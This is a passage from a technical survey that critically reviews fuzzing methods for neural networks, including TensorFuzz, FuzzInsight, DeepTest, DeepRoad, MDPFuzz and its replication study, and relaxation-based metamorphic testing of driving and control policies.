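The errors that TensorFuzz found in all ten of its runs came from a fault that Odena and Goodfellow had planted, a badly written version of cross-entropy, the formula that measures how wrong the network is during training. One way for this formula to go wrong is in turning scores into probabilities:

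probability of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

The largest number that fits in the usual 32-bit format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A score of 89 is enough to cause an overflow, since e⁸⁹ is about 4.5 × 10³⁸. The computer then stores "infinity" in both the numerator and denominator of that score's probability, and dividing them gives NaN ("not a number"). Careful programmers first subtract the highest score from all the scores, which prevents the overflow without changing the probabilities.

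Odena and Goodfellow argue that gradient-based search might not help find such errors, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. That is true in general, but for an overflow like the one above, a search could aim for higher scores.

The fault was planted, so the experiment shows that TensorFuzz can find such errors but not how common they are in real networks. The faulty formula is also part of training, so a finished classifier might never run it. Still, checking for NaNs avoids the central problem of fuzzing image networks, because even large mutations don't produce spurious NaNs.

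### Written specifications

A tester can also set out in advance which images to allow and what the network must do with them. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* uses specifications of this kind. For a picture of a stop sign, one might read:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, for every pixel i
score(stop) − score(any other label) > 0

Here x is the altered image, and l and u are the lowest and highest values allowed for each pixel. The ranges can differ between pixels, so a tester could let the sky vary more than the sign. The condition on the scores can be any linear inequality. For example, requiring the score for "stop" to exceed every other label's score by at least 2 would catch a loss of confidence before the label changed.

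The specification determines whether a mutant was allowed, but somebody still has to choose the ranges. Separate ranges for each pixel also describe movement poorly. To let a white stroke shift sideways, the tester has to let the pixels around it vary from black to white, which also permits random noise.

The paper's experiments require only that the top label stay the same, so in practice the rule is DeepHunter's with pixel limits fixed beforehand. The formal definition takes the required label from the network's prediction on the original image, so a network that consistently classified the stop sign as a yield sign would pass. The software avoids this by comparing the prediction with the correct label.

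Network verifiers can also read a specification written in the VNNLib file format, so if the fuzzer finds no violation, the tester can run a verifier to try to prove that none exists, at least for a small network.

### Counting failures and counting faults

Thousands of failing images can be near-copies of one image, so they shouldn't be counted as thousands of bugs. If a network mislabels a 784-pixel image of a digit by a clear margin, it will almost certainly also mislabel the images that differ from it by one grey level in one pixel, and there are up to 1,568 of those. A fuzzer that removes only exact duplicates could report all of them.

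Software fuzzers have a similar problem, since many inputs can trigger the same crash. But the fault is in a line of code, unlike in a neural network, so engineers can compare where each crash happened, fix that line and check that the other crashes stop.

Researchers have grouped failures in several ways, including by specification. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* reported about 162,000 violations in its main experiment, but they came from only about 440 specifications. Counting each broken specification once gives at most about 440 findings.

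Failures can also be grouped by the image they started from. *FuzzInsight*'s 923,289 failures on CIFAR-100 came from no more than 7,400 photographs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead clustered images that the network mislabelled and that had similar features, then estimated the number of faults by counting each cluster as one. The total then depends on how similar two images have to be to share a cluster.

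These methods can give very different totals. Suppose a network mislabels 600 foggy mutants of 20 stop signs, calling half of them yield signs and half speed limit signs. The total is 600 if we count failures, 20 if we count starting images, two if we count kinds of confusion, and perhaps one if we count weaknesses, with fog as the only one. The last figure is the most useful to a developer and the hardest to calculate. *FuzzInsight* leaves sorting failures into faults to future work, and notes that the faults may be unique to each network.

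One practical test of whether failures share a cause is to retrain the network on half of them and see whether it then gets the other half right.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can't patch a network by hand, but they can train it further on the images it got wrong, with the correct labels. *FuzzInsight* did this separately for each coverage criterion, using only the failures from that criterion, and then tested the network on failures from other criteria. The table gives the average accuracy before and after the further training.

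| Dataset | Fuzzed images, before | Fuzzed images, after | Change on the original test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% | Fell by less than 1 point |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% | Fell by less than 1 point |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% | Fell by about 2 to 3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% | Rose by more than 3.6 points |
| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% | |

The average gain of 77.53 percentage points is a poor measure of how much the networks improved. The fuzzer kept only the images that the network got wrong, so accuracy on them was bound to start near zero. Oddly, it didn't start at exactly zero, perhaps because saving the images rounded their pixel values.

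Keeping only the images that one network mislabels can make any other network look like an improvement. Suppose a network labels 90,000 of 100,000 mutants correctly and a tester keeps the 10,000 failures. A second network also makes 10,000 mistakes, but only half of them are on the same images. On the kept images, the first network scores 0% and the second scores 50%, even though they are equally accurate overall. A fairer baseline would be the first network's accuracy on all 100,000 mutants.

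The test images also closely resemble the retraining images, because they come from different runs of the fuzzer on the same photographs with the same mutations. The network may have been retrained on a foggy version of a photograph and then tested on a blurred version of it. *FuzzInsight* describes the sets as disjoint, which rules out identical images but not different mutants of the same original. A high score could mean that the network had learned to cope with fog and blur in general, or that it had partly memorized those photographs.

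The results on the original test images have a similar flaw. The fuzzer used these images as seeds, so the network was retrained on altered copies of many of them, with the right labels. This makes the network less likely to start misclassifying the images it already classified correctly. *FuzzInsight* still treats the original images as an independent check because retraining didn't use them directly.

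Even so, accuracy on the GTSRB traffic-sign test images fell by 2 to 3.1 points. The network began with 38 mistakes on 12,631 images, so this fall means roughly 290 to 430 mistakes, or 8 to 11 times as many. For a network that reads road signs, that is a lot of extra mistakes to accept in exchange for better results in fog.

The rise on CIFAR-100 is better evidence of real improvement. The seeds were the 7,400 test images that the network already classified correctly, so any new correct answers must have come from the other 2,600. A net rise of 3.6 points means the network learned to recognize at least 360 of those without training on altered copies of them. Part of the gain may have come from training on 7,400 additional photographs.

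Retraining on failures can also lower accuracy on the original images. When the failures were found using TensorFuzz's rule for choosing seeds, accuracy fell by 21 points on average and by 43 on CIFAR-100. *FuzzInsight* attributes this to overfitting, because the failures found with that rule come from a small share of the photographs.

None of this shows whether the fuzzer was needed. Developers already use *data augmentation*, training on randomly rotated, blurred or darkened copies of the training images, whether or not the network gets them wrong. *FuzzInsight* doesn't compare its method with augmentation. Its choice of coverage criterion made very little difference to the gains, which would make sense if the fog and blur produced most of them.

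*RobOT* (Wang et al., 2021) selects tests by how much they are likely to help in retraining, estimated from the network's loss, rather than by neuron coverage. It reports that this improves robustness more than using DeepGini, which selects the images the network is least certain about. This suggests that some failures are worth more than others, but the comparison doesn't show that RobOT improves robustness more than plain data augmentation.

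A direct comparison would retrain three copies of one network with the same number of extra images and the same training time. One copy would get the fuzzer's failures, another the same photographs with the same mutations applied at random, and the third the unaltered photographs. All three would then be tested on new photographs, with some changes that none of them had trained on, such as snow. If the fuzzer's failures didn't improve the network more than the random mutants did, they might still show developers where the network is weak, but they would take more computation to produce without being better training data.

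### When the output is a sentence

Newer models take an image and a question and reply in words, so there is no single label to compare. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that the image or known facts don't support. The fuzzer changes both the image, for instance by adding a distracting background, and the question, for instance by adding irrelevant text or a false claim from an authority. The main oracle compares each reply with lists of right and wrong answers, partly by using a language model as a judge. A reply that matches neither list counts as correct, so the oracle can miss hallucinations that the lists don't anticipate. Fuzzing raised the measured hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2. However, the oracle agreed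 with human annotators only 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a language model that graded replies from 0 to 10. The increases of six to seven points could therefore partly reflect the oracle's errors, if it makes more of them on fuzzed questions. This is quite possible, because fuzzing made the average prompt about 17 times as long, and Zhou and colleagues note that longer prompts often lead to longer answers, which leave more room for unsupported claims.

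## Networks that choose actions

A classifier only labels pictures, but a policy, such as a network that steers a car, chooses actions that affect which pictures it receives next. The first tools for testing driving networks on altered images did not account for this effect, because they evaluated the network's output on each picture separately.

### Steering angles from single pictures

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three networks from a self-driving competition run by Udacity, an online education company. The networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, predict a steering angle from a car's camera. DeepTest applies seven of DeepHunter's eight transformations (all except noise) and adds fog and rain with Photoshop filters. A greedy search, which keeps whatever helps immediately, combines the first seven:

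1. It takes the newest image from a stack of seeds.
2. It applies two transformations with random settings.
3. If the result raises neuron coverage, it keeps the image as a new seed and puts both transformations in a queue to use again.
4. Otherwise it tries another pair, and it gives up on the seed after a set number of failures.

Tian and colleagues justified this use of neuron coverage by showing that coverage varies with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even the strong correlation shows only that Epoch uses more neurons at some angles than at others, not that mistakes are more likely when new neurons are activated. The guided search activated more neurons than single transformations did. In the part of Chauffeur that processes images, for example, it activated 88% of neurons, compared with 75% for single transformations.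 But the gain may have come from combining transformations, which only the guided search did.

Steering has no single right answer, so DeepTest tolerates some error. A picture passes if

(correct angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here the correct angle comes from human labels, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ sets the tolerance. An angle of 1 means 25 degrees. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so if λ is 5, its angle can be off by up to √0.3, or about 14 degrees. Epoch's MSE was 0.10, which allows about 18 degrees with the same λ. A network that steers worse on ordinary pictures can therefore make larger mistakes on altered ones before DeepTest reports them.

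The number of failures depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple transformations | Rain | Fog | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues chose a λ of 5, which gave 6,339 failures. They looked through these themselves and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. This rate is low, but they were judging their own tool and describe the check as subjective and approximate.

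For the simple transformations, DeepTest had already removed many doubtful tests with a filter. It ignored all failures from any setting, such as a 30-degree rotation, that changed the network's average error too much. This makes sense for large rotations, which can change the correct steering angle. But if a mild blur caused large errors on nearly every picture, DeepTest would discard those failures as unfair too, and so hide a serious weakness.

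Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on a random two-thirds of the foggy and rainy pictures. Epoch's mean squared error on the remaining third fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. All the pictures came from one set of driving footage, so many of the test pictures probably had near-identical neighbours in the training set.

### Generated snow and rain

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) objects that DeepTest's weather looks fake. It describes the fog as a dimmed picture mixed with "smoke" and the rain as lines drawn over the original. A tester who sees a steering error on such a picture can't tell whether the fault is in the network or the test.

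DeepRoad adds snow or rain to sunny driving pictures with a model that combines VAEs and GANs. The model learns from sunny driving pictures and from 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. It reduces a sunny picture to a latent vector that describes the scene regardless of the weather, then generates a snowy or rainy version from that vector. DeepRoad reports a failure if the network's steering angles for the two pictures differ by more than a chosen number of degrees, so it doesn't need the correct angle.

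Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity networks:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's result in rain is odd because all 5,279 failures involved a change of more than 40 degrees, with none between 10 and 40. This looks more like one complete breakdown than thousands of separate mistakes.

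Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use earlier frames as a memory. But Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. DeepRoad alters each frame separately, so the texture of the rain or snow could flicker from one frame to the next and look like movement. The same problem may have affected DeepTest, where Rambo in fog produced 4,112 of the 6,339 failures. Rambo's input is the difference between three consecutive frames, so if the fog varied between frames, many of these failures came from sequences that no camera would record.

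Zhang and colleagues judged the realism of single pictures by eye and didn't count false alarms, so their failure counts are weak evidence of how often the networks would steer wrongly in real snow. Even so, their generated snow may well look better than DeepTest's filters.

Xie and colleagues tested DeepHunter on classifiers of digits and photographs, so their results aren't direct evidence about networks that choose actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes DeepHunter as a tool for testing image networks that make decisions.

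### When one action leads to the next

Researchers usually describe a policy's task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the policy observes the current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The next state depends only on the current state and the action.

A wrong action in one step may do no harm. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) showed this in *MDPFuzz* with a network that had won the camera-only track of a competition in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran the network in CARLA 1,000 times from random starting positions, for 100 frames (ten seconds) each time, and forced the steering fully left or right in some randomly chosen frames.

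| Frames with forced steering | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that checking for a changed prediction is too strict a test for a policy, which can often recover in the next few frames. DeepTest and DeepRoad would count each forced change in prediction as a failure.

The experiment doesn't show that the errors those tools found are harmless, though. The forced errors were scattered at random, so a turn to the left could cancel out one to the right. Fog lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so if it makes a network steer too far right, it will probably do so for many frames in a row, and the car may leave the road.

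Changing a single frame also creates a sequence that couldn't happen. If a fuzzer moves a lorry in frame 50, the lorry jumps between frames 49 and 50 and may jump back in frame 51. Some tools change the simulation while it runs and rely on handwritten rules to keep it plausible. Mazouni and colleagues mention one such rule, which stops the weather from changing too quickly.

MDPFuzz avoids the problem by mutating only the starting situation, for example the position of each car. The simulator computes everything that follows and renders every camera frame, so the frames stay consistent with each other. The natural seed for a policy is therefore a starting situation rather than an image.

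### How MDPFuzz searches

MDPFuzz treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. It sees only the states and the rewards.

1. It spends two hours running the policy from random starting situations, which become the seeds.
2. It changes each seed slightly, runs the policy again and calculates the seed's *sensitivity*, which is the change in total reward divided by the size of the change to the seed.
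3. It picks a seed with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. It mutates the seed with small random changes and checks that the result is a legal starting situation.
5. It runs the policy. If there is a collision or another disaster, it saves the situation as a failure.
6. Otherwise it keeps the mutant as a new seed if the total reward was lower than its parent's or if the sequence of states was new.

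Suppose shifting the cars' positions by 2 lowers the total reward from 80 to 60. The sensitivity is then 20/2, or 10, and MDPFuzz will pick this seed twice as often as one with a sensitivity of 5.

The test for new sequences takes the place of code coverage. MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover the possible states and pairs of consecutive states, then calculates

density = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × …

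Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the next one, and p is the estimated density. A low result means that no earlier run was similar. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a new sequence has a density of 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps it and updates its estimates. This raises the sequence's density to 0.048, and the fuzzer no longer treats similar sequences as new. MDPFuzz's method is closer to AFL than *FuzzInsight*'s rule of keeping any mutant more surprising than its parent.

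MDPFuzz checks a new sequence without comparing it with every stored one, so the check takes 0.25 seconds regardless of how many are stored. A direct comparison with 1,000 stored sequences took 54 seconds.

A crash counts against the policy only if a better policy could have avoided it. If the fuzzer starts the car a metre from a wall at full speed, no policy can prevent the crash. In CARLA, Pang and colleagues set the car's starting speed to zero and relied on the simulator to keep other vehicles from causing collisions, so the car could always stay safe by stopping.

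They tested five policies for 12 hours each and averaged the results over three runs:

| Policy | Sees camera images? | Mutated situations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving, learned from rewards | Yes | 3,477 | 162 |
| CARLA driving, learned by imitation | Yes | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu, which keeps aircraft apart | No | 161,543 | 136 |
| Coop Navi, a game in which agents must not collide | No | 531,200 | 81 |
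| BipedalWalker, a two-legged walker | No | 6,602 | 124 |

Only the two driving policies use images, and MDPFuzz tests them by changing where vehicles are instead of altering pixels. The coverage measure doesn't use the images either, and for the first driving policy it describes each state with 17 numbers. These tests can therefore reveal that a policy mishandles certain traffic, but not that it fails in fog or poor light, unless the tester adds those conditions to the starting situation.

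Simulation also makes testing very slow. On the first driving policy, MDPFuzz tried about one mutated situation every 12 seconds over 12 hours. At the 500 runs a second that AFL++'s guide recommends, a software fuzzer would try 21.6 million inputs in that time. With so few tests, a policy fuzzer has more to gain from good guidance, as long as the guidance doesn't take too long to compute.

Pang and colleagues retrained only ACAS Xu on its crashes, labelling the dangerous frames by hand with actions that would avoid a collision. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes instead of 139, while the average reward on 3,000 ordinary situations hardly changed. They chose ACAS Xu partly because it is small. Training the first driving policy takes 57 days, so retraining a large image-based policy on its failures could take a long time.

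### What the replication found

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found far more crashes with its coverage measure than without it. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, who also wrote the 2023 review, checked this claim in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) and reached the opposite conclusion for most tasks.

They first examined the original code and found several bugs. In Coop Navi, the fuzzer stored a reference to each starting situation rather than a copy. The situation changed as the game ran, so the fuzzer mutated final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing.

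The version without coverage existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still computed the coverage values but didn't use them. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that Pang and colleagues tested all the policies this way. If so, the version without coverage had less time for tests, although Mazouni and colleagues accept that this doesn't fully explain the original results.

They fixed the bugs and ran both versions for the same amount of time. The version without coverage found more failures on three of the four tasks, all except CARLA.

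They then rewrote the fuzzer from the published description and added three tasks without images, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi around a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests per task, so a slow coverage measure was no longer a disadvantage. They also included random testing. The results were as follows:

- The version without coverage found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA.
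- Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks. All three methods performed equally on the spacecraft, which failed in only about 0.5% of situations.
- On every task except CARLA, computing coverage more than doubled the total running time.

Mazouni and colleagues also tried different settings for the coverage measure, including 20 combinations of its two main parameters, but none made the measure worthwhile.

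The way MDPFuzz calculates density may be part of the problem. Over 100 frames, the formula multiplies 99 ratios. If every ratio is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003. If every ratio is 1.1, it is about 12,500. Small errors in the estimates can therefore move a sequence across the 0.01 threshold. Mazouni and colleagues found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, and that changing the threshold made little difference.

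This study comes close to the comparison missing from DeepHunter's evaluation, because it removes only the coverage measure. Without coverage, the fuzzer still favours sensitive seeds and keeps mutants that lower the reward. Both signals are based on the policy's performance, and they seem to have been enough to beat random testing.

The evidence is much more limited for policies that take images as input, because CARLA was the only task that used them. Coverage helped on CARLA when Mazouni and colleagues used the original code and hurt when they used their own. The two programs compute coverage differently. For example, the original code caps each ratio at 1, which makes more sequences count as new. Each result also comes from only three runs, in a simulator whose randomness the researchers couldn't fully control.

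Fuzzing may also have a drawback that the failure counts don't show. When Mazouni and colleagues plotted the failures from CARLA and Coop Navi, those from random testing were widely spread, while those from the fuzzers formed clusters. This suggests that a fuzzer can find more crashes than random testing and still miss some kinds of crash, though the plots reduce many dimensions to two and can therefore mislead.

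### Easier problems instead of the same meaning

MDPFuzz needs assurance that each crash was avoidable, and a simulator can't always provide it. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found another way. As Mazouni and colleagues describe it in their 2023 review, Eniser and colleagues' fuzzer changes a situation in a way that should make it easier, which planning researchers call a *relaxation*. The rule is:

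if the policy succeeds in a situation, it should also succeed in an easier version of it

Suppose a car drives safely past a parked lorry. The fuzzer makes the task easier by removing the lorry and starts the car from the same place, but this time it crashes. The crash was avoidable, because the car could have taken the same path as before. The tester can therefore identify the failure without knowing the best action or comparing the policy with another one.

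This rule allows much larger mutations than semantic preservation does. Removing a lorry can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the new picture would fail DeepHunter's pixel limits. The correct action may also change, since the car no longer has to steer around it. The rule still applies because it compares the difficulty of two situations instead of the meaning of two pictures. It should work equally well for a policy that takes images as input, as long as the simulator can redraw the scene.

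Someone then has the difficult job of defining what counts as an easier version of each task, and an obvious choice can be wrong. Removing a lorry from moving traffic, for example, might let the car behind it speed up and make the situation more dangerous. The rule also misses any weakness that makes the policy fail in both the original and easier versions. Mazouni and colleagues add that the method handles only conditions that must hold at every moment, such as not colliding. It can't yet check requirements that unfold over time, such as eventually reaching a destination.

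They also review a 2022 method by Steinmetz and colleagues that counts a failure as a bug if some other policy does better. This covers failures with no easier version to compare with, but it works only when the tester knows exactly how the environment behaves and nothing in it is random.

Researchers have continued to use relations of this kind. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies them to states and actions to express knowledge about a task, without assuming that any particular action the policy chose was correct. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies that learn from rewards, cites Eniser and colleagues' work as a reason to support metamorphic relations, but warns that a policy can satisfy every relation and still be wrong.

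Relaxation works in only one direction, which limits its use for weather. If a car drives safely in fog but crashes on the same road in clear air, the rule identifies a bug, assuming that fog only makes driving harder. Testers more often want to know about a car that drives safely in clear air but crashes in fog. The rule can't show whether that crash is a bug, because the car failed on the harder problem. The tester has to show in some other way that the crash was avoidable, for example by checking that the car could have slowed down or stopped.
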